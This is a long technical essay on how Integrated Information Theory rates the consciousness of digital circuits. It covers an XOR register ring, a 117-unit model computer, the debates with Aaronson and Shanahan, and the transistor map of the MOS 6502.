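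The reply does not address the charge about testing, because a difference in wiring between two circuits is not evidence that their experiences differ. IIT's proponents plan to test the theory on people, whose reports they can compare with its predictions, and then extend it to other systems. Hanson and Walker's dilemma is less of a problem for the first step, because people who take part in experiments have broadly similar brains, and nobody replaces a brain with an equivalent that lacks feedback. It remains a problem for the second step. Two tollbooths that behave identically cannot provide evidence for or against what IIT implies about either one, so the theory's conclusions about a counter rest on its axioms and on what it gets right about human brains.

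## A ring of XOR registers: a high value at one level of description

None of the circuits above has a φs of more than 2 ibits as a whole. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates*, describes a clocked circuit hardly more complicated than a counter. At the level of registers, it has a φs of at least 4 ibits, and its Φ grows with the size of the circuit faster than any fixed exponential.

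The system is a ring of N two-state units. At every step, each unit takes the XOR of its own state and the states of the next two units clockwise, so it becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1.

### The two theorems

The first theorem is that the whole ring has a higher φs than any smaller set of its units, in every state and for every N of at least 8 that is not divisible by 3. The ring is therefore a complex, as long as a modeller compares only sets of these units. Mayeux proves that every smaller set has a φs below 4 ibits and that the whole ring has at least 4. The theorem is worded as "more than 4" for the ring, which goes beyond the proof, and the value for eight units is exactly 4, but the conclusion needs only "at least 4".

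If the number of registers in the ring is not a multiple of 3, every state has exactly one predecessor. In a ring of nine, by contrast, all zeros and the repeating pattern 110110110 both lead to all zeros, because every group of three neighbours contains either no 1s or two.

XOR makes the cuts easy to count. If a cut severs any input of a unit, the unit's next value becomes a coin toss, which costs 1 ibit. The loss is therefore the number of units that lose an input. The loss per connection counts every possible connection between the severed parts, whether or not a wire exists. For eight units:

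| Cut | Loss in ibits | Possible connections severed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs to one unit | 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| All inputs to one half of the ring | 2 | 16 | 0.125 |
| Three arcs of three, three and two units | 4 | 36 | 0.111 |

The last cut has the lowest loss per connection, so φs is 4. If the loss were not divided by the number of connections, the first cut would be the weakest and φs would be 1. A set of six units that leaves out two on opposite sides of the ring would then tie with the whole ring, which would no longer be a complex.

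The second theorem gives a lower bound on Φ for the same values of N, but only in the state where every unit is 1:

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 16, the exponent N²/8 is 32, so the bound is 2³² × 2⁻¹⁶ / 32 − 1, or 2,047 ibits. For 20 units it is about 27 million, and for 40 units about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. For 11 units or fewer the formula gives a negative number and says nothing.

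Φ is so large because it includes the overlaps among causes and effects. Every run of at least three neighbouring units specifies a cause and an effect that its parts do not. Mayeux shows that at least N²/8 of these runs contain any given unit, and every group of two or more of them adds a term to Φ. The number of groups doubles with each extra run. This lower bound is far below the true value. An exhaustive calculation for eight units found 35 overlapping causes and effects at each unit, which puts Φ above a billion ibits.

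Mayeux used IIT 4.0 as Albantakis and colleagues published it in 2023. Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, has verified both theorems. Mayeux fixed the statements in advance, and language models wrote most of the formal proofs. Mayeux also claims that runs of neighbours are the only sets with an irreducible cause and effect. This claim was tested on rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units but not checked in Lean, and neither theorem needs it. Lean also cannot check whether the formal definitions, which Mayeux wrote, match the published ones, and the paper reports no comparison by anyone else.

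### Building it

Each unit needs one flip-flop and two XOR gates. The first gate combines the flip-flop's own bit with its neighbour's. The second combines the result with the bit from the next flip-flop along the ring, and its output goes to the first flip-flop's input. All the flip-flops share a clock. With the delays used for the counter, a cycle needs 30 + 20 + 20 + 15 = 85 picoseconds, well within the 330 available at 3 gigahertz. A ring of sixteen units takes 16 flip-flops and 32 gates, or fewer than a thousand transistors. A large processor has room for millions of these rings.

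In the all-ones state, the first gate of each unit outputs 0, the second outputs 1, and the flip-flop captures the 1 it already held. Only the clock signal and the circuitry it drives inside the flip-flops change state.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, write that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even while faithfully simulating a human brain. The ring is not strictly a counterexample, because it cannot run programs. But it is built from the same parts as a computer, and at the level of registers sixteen of its bits have a Φ of more than two thousand ibits.

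### The same hardware at one gate delay

Suppose a modeller treats the gates, the flip-flops and the clock as separate units, with a time step of one gate delay (20 picoseconds) and a clock period of sixteen steps. The sixteen-bit ring then has 52 units: 16 flip-flops, 32 gates and 4 units that track the clock's position. Most of the theorems' assumptions no longer hold.

| Assumption | Registers, one cycle per step | Gates, flip-flops and clock, one gate delay per step |
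|---|---|---|
| Units have two states and respond independently | Holds | Holds |
| Each unit is the XOR of itself and the next two | Holds | Fails: gates combine two inputs, and flip-flops mostly keep their values |
| Each state has exactly one predecessor | Holds | Fails: most steps erase the second gates' old outputs |
| The state is all ones and stays so | Holds | Fails: half the gates output 0, and the clock keeps moving |

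Between clock edges the ring falls apart into one-bit complexes of 1 ibit each under IIT 4.0, as the counter's register did.

The ring has a φs of 4 ibits and a flip-flop has 1 ibit, so if φs alone decided between these two descriptions, it would favor the registers. However, the theorems apply to the chip only if each flip-flop with its two gates is a legitimate macro unit and no other grain has a higher φs, and nobody has shown that either condition holds.

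The first condition looks unlikely to hold under the 2026 test for macro units. Between clock edges, the flip-flop influences its gates but they do not influence it, so the three parts together have a φs of zero, while the flip-flop alone has 1 ibit. The modeller could instead take the flip-flop as the unit and leave the gates in the background. But some gate always combines values from two different flip-flops, and the rule for background parts replaces one of those values with noise. The NAND gate kept part of its function under this rule, but the XOR of any bit and a fair random bit is also random. Every flip-flop's next value would therefore be random, and the ring's φs would be zero.

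The theorems do not attempt the search that the second condition requires, because they compare the ring only with smaller sets of its own units at the same step. In the eight-unit ring, even-numbered and odd-numbered units do not affect each other over two cycles, so φs is zero. Over three cycles, a bit's new value is the XOR of five present bits: its own and those one, three, five and six places on. Counting damaged units as before gives a φs of 6 ibits, against 4 over one cycle. So even if flip-flops were legitimate units, one cycle would not be the step with the highest φs, unless the test for units ruled out the three-cycle step.

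### The ring under the revised measure

Under the 2025 revision, a ring that never makes an error has a φs of zero in every state, as does an error-free latch. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ per bit per cycle, a ring of sixteen units has a φs of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ ibits.

More errors would raise the value. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* gives an exact formula for the φs of a simpler ring, in which each of n units copies its neighbour correctly with probability η. The φs is the smaller of 2ηⁿ log₂(2η) and −n log₂ η. For sixteen units it peaks at about 0.96 ibits, when each copy fails about 4% of the time, and for very large rings the peak approaches 1 ibit. In the XOR ring the weakest cut affects four units instead of two, so a 4 replaces the first 2 in the formula. The peak for sixteen units is then about 1.4 ibits, with each flip-flop wrong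 about once in seventeen cycles, which is far too often for a practical register.

Mayner and colleagues revise the formula for φs, which selects the complex, but the revision may still leave Φ enormous. At realistic error rates, a set's φs is roughly proportional to its number of units, so the whole ring still has a slightly higher φs than any part of it and remains a complex at this grain. If Φ is then calculated as in IIT 4.0, a ring with a φs of 10⁻¹⁹ ibits still has thousands of ibits or more of Φ. Only a perfectly error-free ring, which nobody can build, stops being a complex.

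### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's answer

Critics of IIT have long argued that it attributes consciousness to trivial circuits. The best-known version of this argument is a May 2014 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He considered a system that only multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, an operation similar to the error correction in a DVD player. Under an early version of the measure, its Φ is half of the information the system holds, so with a large enough n it would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Aaronson took this as a refutation. Since nobody can measure consciousness directly, he argued, a theory has to give sensible answers in clear cases before anyone trusts it in hard ones. He also complained that the way the measure normalised its cuts had let him raise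 Φ by making the system less integrated. The ring's φs of 4 depends on a later form of that normalisation.

Aaronson anticipated the reply that Φ might fall if the units were the logic gates themselves. He answered that a network can be highly integrated even when each gate connects to only about three others, and that feeding the output back in as the next input would supply the feedback IIT requires. Mayeux's ring supports his point about sparse wiring. Aaronson's point about feedback is weaker for clocked hardware, because a chip that repeats an operation this way needs flip-flops to hold each result, and those flip-flops separate the bits between clock edges.

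Instead of using this defence, Tononi accepted that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a flat square grid of them would be enough. Aaronson quotes and answers his 14-page reply in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense and that the theory should be tested against established facts, such as the fact that removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, although it has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex. He also argued that looking at a blank wall is a richly structured experience, in which every point is near to or far from every other, and that a grid's causal relations have the same structure.

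Aaronson replied that the cerebellum might have a consciousness of its own that nobody could report. If intuition is good enough to dismiss that possibility, he wrote, it is also good enough to dismiss a conscious grid. This is a fair criticism of using the cerebellum as evidence about consciousness in general, but the cerebellum is still evidence about which parts of the brain support the consciousness that people report. Aaronson did not change his mind. Five years later he gave a talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, whose subtitle refers to the theory's failure.

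Aaronson also asked why a row of gates along a rope should not be conscious if, as Tononi held, a grid is. Under the measure used at the time, Φ for a row stays small however long the row is, while Φ for a square grid grows with the square root of the number of gates. The ring is a rope with its ends joined, and under IIT 4.0 its φs stays small, as Aaronson said, remaining below 8 ibits at any length. But the theory now measures the quantity of consciousness by Φ, which grows without limit as the ring gets longer. In that respect, the current version of IIT is further from common sense than the one Aaronson criticised.

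### Whether a large Φ means much consciousness

Barrett and colleagues offer a different defence, in which a grid can have a high Φ without being richly conscious. They propose describing a system's consciousness by several quantities, such as its average Φ over time, how much its causes and effects change, and how complex their structure is. A grid of inactive gates never changes state, so the contents of its consciousness would never change. Its uniform wiring would give it, at most, an experience of empty space.

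The ring fits this description well in the all-ones state, where its bits never change and all its units follow the same rule, but not in other states. A sixteen-bit ring that starts with a single 1 passes through sixteen different states before it returns to the first. The exclusion theorem covers all of them, although nobody has proved a bound on Φ for any state except all ones. Uniform wiring would still limit the ring's structure in other states, but the argument based on unchanging bits would no longer apply.

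The defence also changes the theory. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that IIT equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness, but they reject Φ as a measure of a system's overall conscious state. They write that, under IIT, an inactive grid would have an experience when first assembled and none afterwards while it stays inactive. The formulas of IIT 4.0 contain no such condition. They take a table and a present state, so the result is the same whether the system entered that state a moment ago or has been in it for a year.

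## A 117-unit model computer: the theory's own analysis

Mayeux's ring cannot run a program, so it does not show how IIT treats a machine that can. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues designed such a machine in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025). It is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as bits so that a user can change the program without rewiring anything. They had it simulate a system of four units and applied IIT to both the computer and the system. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brains, without replicating our experience.

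The model predates the paper. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will, describes a computer of 117 logic gates that is functionally equivalent to a four-unit system. According to the essay, the computer is only an aggregate of causal "dust", too fragmented to exist as one thing.

### The target and the machine

The target has four two-state units, P, Q, R and S, and its present state determines its next state. Its transition table therefore has sixteen rows, each giving a four-bit next state, for 64 bits in all. Any computer that stores those bits and can look up the row for the current state can simulate the target.

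Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a research proposal from November 2025, list the computer's parts:

- The data registers hold the state of the simulation. Four of their bits, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, stand for the target's four units.
- The program and instruction registers hold the target's table.
- The multiplexer, a selecting circuit, combines the present state with the table to find the next state.
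- The buffers keep that result until the data registers are ready for it.
- The clock and its frequency dividers decide when the data registers load. A frequency divider produces one tick for every two it receives, so a chain of them turns a fast clock into a slow one.

If the data registers hold 1010, for example, the multiplexer selects the successor stored for 1010 and passes it to the buffers. P′, Q′, R′ and S′ keep their old values until the clock lets them load the new ones. The whole cycle takes eight updates, so reading the four bits once every eight updates gives the target's sequence of states for as long as the computer and the target both run.

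The 117 units are idealised Boolean elements that are either ON or OFF and follow fixed logical rules. Marshall and colleagues note that the transition table of an artificial system can be derived from its architecture and update rules, and they measured no transistors to fill it in. All 117 units update at the same instant. In a physical chip only the flip-flops do that, while the gates between them change whenever new voltages reach them. The model thus has a universal time step that no signal in a real chip provides, and its clock cycle lasts eight of these steps. The results describe a logic diagram at a time step of roughly one gate delay, and the questions about voltages from the earlier cases are settled before the calculation starts.

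### What the calculation gives

Under IIT 4.0 the target is a single complex. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give its Φ as 391.25 ibits in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. As in Mayeux's ring, overlaps explain how only four units can reach such a value. Four units have fifteen non-empty subsets, and there are more than 32,000 ways to choose two or more of those subsets.

The computer as a whole has a φs of zero. It splits into 24 complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues report that this result holds across the computer's states. In IIT each complex would be a separate subject, so adding their Φ values has no meaning, but even the sum could not exceed 144.

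φs is zero for the full set of 117 units because some parts only send signals to the rest. In the cycle above, the clock drives the data registers and receives nothing back, and no step alters the stored table. Either part alone would be enough to make φs zero.

Multiplexers, which pass on only one of their inputs at a time, split the rest further. In the textbook design, one output bit needs sixteen AND gates, one for each possible state, and an OR gate that combines them. When the state is 1010, only the AND gate for 1010 can be ON. If it is ON, it keeps the OR gate ON whatever the other fifteen do, so under IIT, cutting their connections to the OR gate loses nothing. Those fifteen connect to nothing else, so no larger set that includes any of them can have a φs above zero in that state.

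The data registers, the multiplexer and the buffers form a loop, but for most of the eight updates the data registers keep their bits whatever the buffers contain. As in the counter, a connection that has no effect at the present step adds no integrated information.

Findlay and colleagues then changed the target to four new units, W, X, Y and Z, that followed Rule 110. Under this rule, each cell in a row has a next value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The new target's cause-effect structure differed substantially from the old one's, but the computer's fragments stayed small and much alike.

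The program is part of the model, stored as the states of some of the 117 units. Loading another program moves the computer to a different row of its transition table but doesn't change the table. The wiring that breaks the machine up is therefore the same whichever program it runs. For the same reason, Marshall and colleagues argue from the architecture that the design could grow to simulate a target of any size while its causal structure stayed simple. Nobody has run the calculation on a larger version.

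### Four registers that match the target

Marshall and colleagues accept that it is natural to treat a computer's gates, registers or processing units as black boxes. They report that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's structure at these larger grains, because its legitimate units do not correspond to the functions it performs and its bottlenecks, the few central components that all signals pass through, rule out a large complex. Albantakis and colleagues had already applied the test for units to software, and wrote that real neurons probably pass it but "virtual" neurons in a computer program do not.

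The obvious candidates are four black boxes, one each for P, Q, R and S, whose outputs are P′, Q′, R′ and S′, read every eight updates. At face value, these boxes have the same table as the target. An experimenter who sets the four bits to any state at the start of a cycle and waits eight updates will find the state the target would have reached in one update. The boxes would therefore also have the target's Φ.

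IIT's rules for macro units exclude this description. The analysis below applies these rules, as Marshall and colleagues set them out in *Intrinsic units*, to the computer as described above.

Two of the rules are obstacles to putting the multiplexer inside the boxes. Boxes cannot share parts, and the circuits that read the present state serve all four output bits, so only one box can contain them. Each box must also be more irreducible than any of its parts. A box made of one data register bit, its buffer and some share of the multiplexer fails this requirement at most updates, because the register keeps its bit without help. Under IIT 4.0, the register alone then has a φs of 1 ibit and the box as a whole has zero.

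The modeller could instead make each register bit a unit and leave the multiplexer in the background. Noise then replaces some of the multiplexer's inputs, as it did for the NAND gate and the XOR ring. For example, if the AND gate that should respond only to 1010 is assigned to P′, it receives the true value of P′ and three fair random bits. Whenever P′ is 1, the gate selects its row one time in eight, whether the actual state is 1010 or 1111. The four bits therefore no longer behave like the target.

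Giving every simulated bit a private multiplexer would remove the sharing but would not help. The private circuit would still lose the other three bits if it were in the background, and would still make its box reducible if it were inside the box.

Marshall and colleagues justify the background rule by arguing that units must combine one another's effects themselves. Background parts contribute no causal power to a complex, so they cannot do this combining for it. The rule does pick out a physical difference between the two systems. In the target, P itself responds to the signals from the other units, whereas in the computer, P′ only stores a result that a separate circuit has computed. But the rule assumes that this difference matters to consciousness, so it cannot be used to show that it does.

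The published findings therefore depend to different degrees on how the computer is wired and on what counts as a unit.

| Finding | What it depends on | Effect of choosing other units |
|---|---|---|
| The whole machine has a φs of zero | No signal returns to the clock or the stored program | None: a box that joined the clock to a register would itself be reducible |
| It splits into 24 complexes of at most 6 | Gates as units, one update as the step | The number and size of the pieces could change |
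| A new program changes little | The program counts as states of units | If the program were background, the table of the four data bits would change with it |
| The four data bits lack the target's Φ | The rules for boxes and background | Without those rules, the bits have the target's table and its Φ |

A physical version of the computer would have a nonzero φs, but the NAND gate's case suggests that it would be too small to matter.

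### Both systems under the revised measure

All these figures come from IIT 4.0. Under the 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues, the target's φs falls to zero too. Its next state is certain, so the differentiation of its effect is zero, which makes φs zero for the four units together and for every subset of them. Differentiation on the cause side can be above zero if two earlier states could equally well have led to the present one, but φs is still zero. Every set of units in the computer has zero φs for the same reason.

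Grouping parts into macro units doesn't change this, because a group must have φs above zero to count as a macro unit, and in a deterministic model no group does. So neither system contains a complex at any grain, and the value of 391.25 no longer measures any consciousness. The two systems are still functionally equivalent, but under IIT neither now has any experience, so the contrast that Findlay and colleagues set out to show disappears.

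Marshall and colleagues propose to make both the simulated system and the computer indeterministic, and to tune the computer until its large-scale behaviour matches the system's. They plan this for a neuromorphic computer, whose circuits imitate neurons, but the 117-unit computer needs the same changes.

Only heavy noise could raise φs substantially. Suppose that each state of a four-unit target has its own successor and that each unit independently goes to the wrong value with probability e. The favoured next state then has probability p = (1 − e)⁴. Differentiation is −log₂ p, specification is p × log₂(16p), and φs cannot exceed either. With e at 1%, differentiation limits φs to 0.058 ibits. The two quantities are equal at about 1.2 ibits, when e is about 19%, so φs cannot exceed that value and can reach it only at that error rate. A data register in the simulating computer would have to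 carry its bit through eight updates with the same total error, which means a failure rate of about 3% per update, or less if the multiplexer also makes mistakes.

Pseudo-random numbers from a program would not supply the noise, because they are deterministic. A physical random-number generator wired to the registers would not supply it over a single update either, because IIT calculates effects with the background in its present state, which includes the random bit the generator has already drawn. Over several updates the generator would draw new bits, and these would count as noise. The simplest solution is to make every unit slightly unreliable.

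Noise would not raise the whole machine's Φ above zero, because cutting a connection that does not exist still loses nothing. The target's Φ, the number and size of the computer's fragments, and the step length at which each scores highest all need recalculating. The comparison also needs a measure of the difference between two cause-effect structures that does not depend on how the units are labelled. Marshall and colleagues list this among the methods they still have to develop.

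### Shanahan's twin

IIT here opposes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Tononi and Koch had rejected this view before the 117-unit model was published. They compared a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, replied with a version of a thought experiment popularised by the philosopher David Chalmers. Tiny devices enter a person's brain and take it over one neuron at a time. Each device sends a neuron's incoming signals to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its output. When two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, their connection moves too. In the end the entire brain is a simulation, and by stipulation the person's behaviour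 never changes.

Shanahan supposes that the person is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan of his head. He can doubt the scan, deny his own consciousness or withdraw his objection to functionalism, and Shanahan expects him to do the last. To keep their position, Tononi and Koch would have to say that the Twin is wrong about his own consciousness.

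Defenders of IIT accept that consequence. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so functional tests alone cannot establish it, and the Twin's protests count only as doing. The paper also allows that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Whether the procedure preserves consciousness under IIT therefore depends on what replaces the neurons. The theory cannot accommodate Shanahan's version, in which the neurons become entries in a computer's memory. Separate artificial neurons, wired like the originals, might preserve consciousness, though under the 2026 rules each would also have to pass the test for a macro unit. A chip that computed a neuron's output through one-way logic would fail that test.

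Shanahan's harder question is how Tononi knows that he is not the Twin. Both men make the same claims, through matching chains of cause and effect. Shanahan argues that a high Φ plays no causal role in a person's certainty of being conscious, since nobody reaches that certainty by scanning their brain and calculating Φ. *Only what exists can cause* offers material for an answer by claiming that only something that exists for itself can properly cause anything. On this view, Tononi's statement begins in a conscious complex and the Twin's begins in dust. This gives experience a role in Tononi's report, but neither man can use it to discover which of the two he is, because their statements are identical.

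Marshall and colleagues suggest that evolutionary pressure has made function and experience go together in humans. That is a reason to trust people's reports in experiments, but not the Twin's.

Shanahan also imagines offering a person $10,000 to have their Twin tortured, after which the memory is erased and the biological brain restored. Anyone who truly believed IIT should take the money, since the Twin feels nothing, but Shanahan doubts that even its most dedicated adherent would. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a person who is 95% sure of IIT still faces a one-in-twenty chance of real agony and can reasonably refuse. If everyone refused, that would show only that nobody is certain of the theory, which its defenders can admit.

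### Which level of the machine counts

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that the debate tends to merge, whether computation determines consciousness and whether a digital machine can be conscious. A theory can answer no to the first and yes to the second, if digital hardware can have the right physical organisation. The paper classes IIT's objection as one about physical implementation, below the level of algorithms. The 117-unit result fits that distinction, because Marshall and colleagues limit it to conventional stored-program designs and leave the question open for other kinds of hardware.

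Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, call the result of Findlay and colleagues a sharp modern form of the claim that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They answer it by distinguishing three relations. A system *simulates* another when an observer interprets its states as standing for the other's, as when a climate model's numbers stand for pressures. It *implements* a computation when its physical states change as the computation requires, across all the inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined. It *intrinsically realises* the computation when those states are also real distinctions within the system that affect what it does.

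Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on organisation that a system has in itself, then any system with the same organisation has the same conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that every simulation is conscious or that any present computer qualifies. They agree with IIT that matching a system's outward behaviour is not enough, because a giant lookup table could do that. The internal mechanisms must also match under intervention.

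The four data bits pass part of this test. P′ affects what the machine does next, however an observer labels it. Setting P′ alters the other bits eight updates later exactly as setting P in the target alters the other units one step later. But an experimenter can also cut the target's connection from Q to P, and the computer has no corresponding wire. To get the same effect, the experimenter would have to rewrite the stored table. Whether the computer realises the target's organisation therefore depends on which interventions count. Kanai and Ma leave that question to theories of consciousness. In IIT, the cuts that matter are those between the machine's own legitimate units.

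Chandaria and colleagues observe that the target and the computer run different algorithms. The target updates four interacting units at once, while the computer looks up a stored answer. A functionalist who ties consciousness to the algorithm, and not just to the sequence of states, can therefore agree that the two systems differ, so the result does not refute this form of functionalism. Findlay and colleagues would reply that a computer could also simulate the individual neurons of a brain, and that their conclusion does not depend on the function simulated. Such a program would reproduce the brain's organisation at the level of neurons, while the hardware would still be fetching and selecting bits. The dispute would again be about which of those levels determines experience.

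Chandaria and colleagues treat that as an open question. They arrange theories in a hierarchy of five levels, from behaviour to the organism in its environment, and divide their credence among them. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the credences and how one reads the evidence. They warn that this range shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

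Under IIT, the level is not a free choice, because only the grain with the highest φs exists for the system itself. The four data bits in the 117-unit machine have the same table as the target, which is an integrated complex under IIT 4.0. But the rules about boxes and background exclude the bits before their φs is compared with that of the gates. Defenders of IIT can argue that those rules follow from the principle that no causal power should count twice. A functionalist who doesn't accept that principle can accept every number in the analysis and still hold that the simulated system is present in four registers read once every eight updates.

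## A real processor: transistors, registers or the whole chip

The 117-unit computer exists only as a logic diagram. To apply IIT to a manufactured chip, a modeller needs a full map of its transistors and a way to set and read the state of each one. Both are public for the MOS 6502, an eight-bit processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and, in nearly identical versions, the Commodore 64 and an Atari game console.

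### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

A volunteer group called Visual6502 dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced its wires and transistors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated one of these chips, the MOS 6502, starting up three video games and applied standard neuroscience methods to the results. The methods revealed patterns but not the hierarchy of registers, adders and gates that engineering students learn.

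The map is more useful for IIT than that finding. It contains 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The team inferred another 1,018 that act as pull-ups, which always conduct and keep a wire at high voltage unless a switch connects it to ground. The 6502 therefore lacks the complementary transistor pairs of a modern inverter.

In the simulation, each transistor is on or off and each wire is high or low. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's change from off to on as a "spike", because this was the closest match to a neuron firing. The programmer mist64 lists 1,725 wires in *perfect6502*, a C version of the simulator. A transistor is on whenever the wire at its control terminal is high, so the states of at most 1,725 wires determine the states of all 3,510 transistors. As with the NAND gate, the wires make better units than the transistors.

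According to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, the simulator leaves out resistance, capacitance, leakage and delays, and advances half a clock cycle at a time. When a switch joins two regions of wire that are both cut off from supply and ground, the simulator gives both the voltage of the region with more components, a rule the group calls "completely non-physical". On the real chip, the two charges mix and the voltage may end up between 0 and 1. Noise could then push it to either value, but both wires would always take the same one. This breaks conditional independence, as the latch released from 00 did. The simulator avoids the problem only because its rule is deterministic.

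### The size of the table

A TPM with the wires as units would have 2¹⁷²⁵ rows, or about 2 × 10⁵¹⁹, and one with the switches as units would have about 4 × 10¹⁰⁵⁶. Nobody could fill in either table by watching the chip run. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game, which is only about ten million clock cycles.

The simulator can replace the table because it calculates the next state from any state on demand. In a deterministic model, it can also rule out some wires in the search for complexes. The modeller flips one wire, runs one step, and compares the result with an undisturbed run. If no other wire differs, cutting that wire's outputs loses nothing, so the wire cannot belong to any complex larger than itself in that state. Jonas and Kording's simulator ran a thousand clock cycles per second, so testing all 1,725 wires in one state would take about two seconds. The modeller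 would still have to search for complexes among the remaining wires, and repeat the test in other states and at other grains.

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on permanently and checked whether each of three games still started. Of these changes, 1,560 kept all three games from starting and 1,565 had no effect on whether any of them started. The results do not show how one part affects another over a single step, which an IIT analysis requires.

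Apple's M4, a tablet and laptop processor from 2024, has 28 billion transistors by the company's count, about eight million times the number of switches in the 6502. If each transistor were treated as one two-state unit, the number of rows in the M4's table would have more than eight billion digits.

### The argument from sparse wiring

IIT's proponents have usually based their arguments about chips on the wiring instead. Tononi and Koch accept that a physical computer is as real as the brain it simulates, so it needs an analysis of its own. They expected that a computer would probably break into many small complexes with low Φ rather than form one large complex. Shanahan explains their reasoning, which is that a transistor's next state depends on only a tiny fraction of the other components, whatever program the computer runs. He describes the claim as a hypothesis.

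Albantakis and Tononi restated it in 2021 in *What we are is more than what we do*. They acknowledge that digital computers contain feedback, and put more weight on the contrast between the computer's modular, engineered design and the densely interconnected cortex. They write that a computer would likely "break down into many parts that lack any meaningful causal structure", regardless of its software. Both statements are inferred from wiring rather than calculated.

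Sparse wiring limits φs, and the IIT 4.0 formula shows by how much. Suppose a modeller divides n deterministic units into two equal halves and cuts every connection from the first half to the second. If there are L such connections, the cut loses at most L ibits, because replacing one input with a coin toss can at most halve the probability of the next state. The cut severs n²/4 possible connections, so it loses at most 4L/n² ibits per possible connection. φs is the loss from the cut with the lowest loss per possible connection. That cut severs fewer than n² possible connections, so φs is below 4L. If a modeller could divide the 6502 so that only 100 connections ran from one half to the other, the whole chip's φs would be below 400 ibits, compared with a ceiling of 1,725 for the same number of densely connected units.

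The same reasoning does not cap Φ, which grows without limit in Mayeux's sparsely wired XOR ring. So the small number of inputs to each transistor cannot by itself keep a chip's Φ low. The argument also depends on the chip's modular design and clock, whose effects differ between levels of description.

### From single wires to the whole chip

With all 1,725 wires as units, φs is zero, because the wire that brings the clock signal onto the chip affects other wires but is not affected by any of them. Without wires of this kind, the remaining core still has many loops, such as the path from the accumulator (the register that holds results) through the adder and back.

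The 6502's clock breaks most of these loops. Its two phases are never active together, and designers using such a clock place switches so that each loop through the logic has at least one switch off in each phase. A wire behind a switch that is off keeps its charge for a while. NESdev Wiki's *Visual circuit tutorial* describes this form of storage in related Nintendo chips. Over half a cycle or less, nothing on the other side of the switch affects the wire, so cutting that connection loses nothing. Only single wires and the small loops that hold one bit each should remain. The argument is strongest here, though it relies more on clocking than on sparse wiring.

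Over a full clock cycle, a part can depend on many others instead of just a few. When a 64-bit processor adds two numbers, the top bit of the sum can depend on all 128 input bits. The modular design also matters more at this level, because an instruction reads only a few registers. A register that nothing reads has no effect on any other in that cycle, so every larger set that includes it has a φs of zero. The same is true of unread bits in cache, the memory inside the processor. A 16-megabyte cache holds about 134 million bits, and a typical read uses 512 of them.

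The registers in use can still form small complexes, if we accept register bits as units. Suppose every instruction adds 1 plus the carry flag, which records whether the last addition overflowed, to a one-bit accumulator. The new bit is 1 if the old bit and the flag were equal, and the new flag is 1 if either was 1. When the bit is 1 and the flag is 0, the pair has a φs of 2 ibits under IIT 4.0. One cycle later the bit is 0 and the flag is 1, and φs is zero, because the flag will stay at 1 whatever the bit is. Complexes therefore appear and disappear as the program and its data change, although φs for the whole set of registers stays at zero.

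The claim that software makes no difference is harder to defend over longer time steps. A programmer could write a short loop for the 6502 that updates the sixteen-bit XOR ring, with the ring's state stored in two bytes. Setting those bytes before one pass through the loop and reading them afterward would give the ring's table. Taken at face value, the bits would have a φs of at least 4 ibits, and a Φ above two thousand when all of them were 1. Each transistor would still have only a few inputs. This sparse wiring limits what can influence what within a short time, but a program can connect any stored bits over enough cycles. IIT's rules for macro units and background parts exclude this description, just as they exclude the one based on the four data bits of the 117-unit computer. So the claim that Φ stays low "whatever program runs" depends on those rules.

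Finally, the modeller could treat the whole chip as one unit with two states, such as an even or odd number of wires at 1. This cannot produce a large value, because a two-state unit can specify at most 1 ibit about itself. The chip would also fail the test for a macro unit, because its parts together have a φs of zero.

### What a transistor diagram leaves out

The 6502 has some undocumented instructions whose results can't be predicted from the diagram. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* attributes such cases to circuits that drive the same wire in opposite directions and leave it at an in-between voltage. The best-known example, opcode 8B, reads and writes the accumulator at the same time, which closes a loop that the clock normally keeps open.

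According to NESdev Wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)*, the result of this instruction depends on the chip's model, manufacturing variations, supply voltage and temperature. Enthusiasts ran all 16.8 million combinations of its three input bytes on a range of chips. On several of them, a simple formula predicted every result. On one chip from 1984, between 150,000 and 450,000 results differed from the formula, and the same inputs sometimes gave 3 and sometimes 11.

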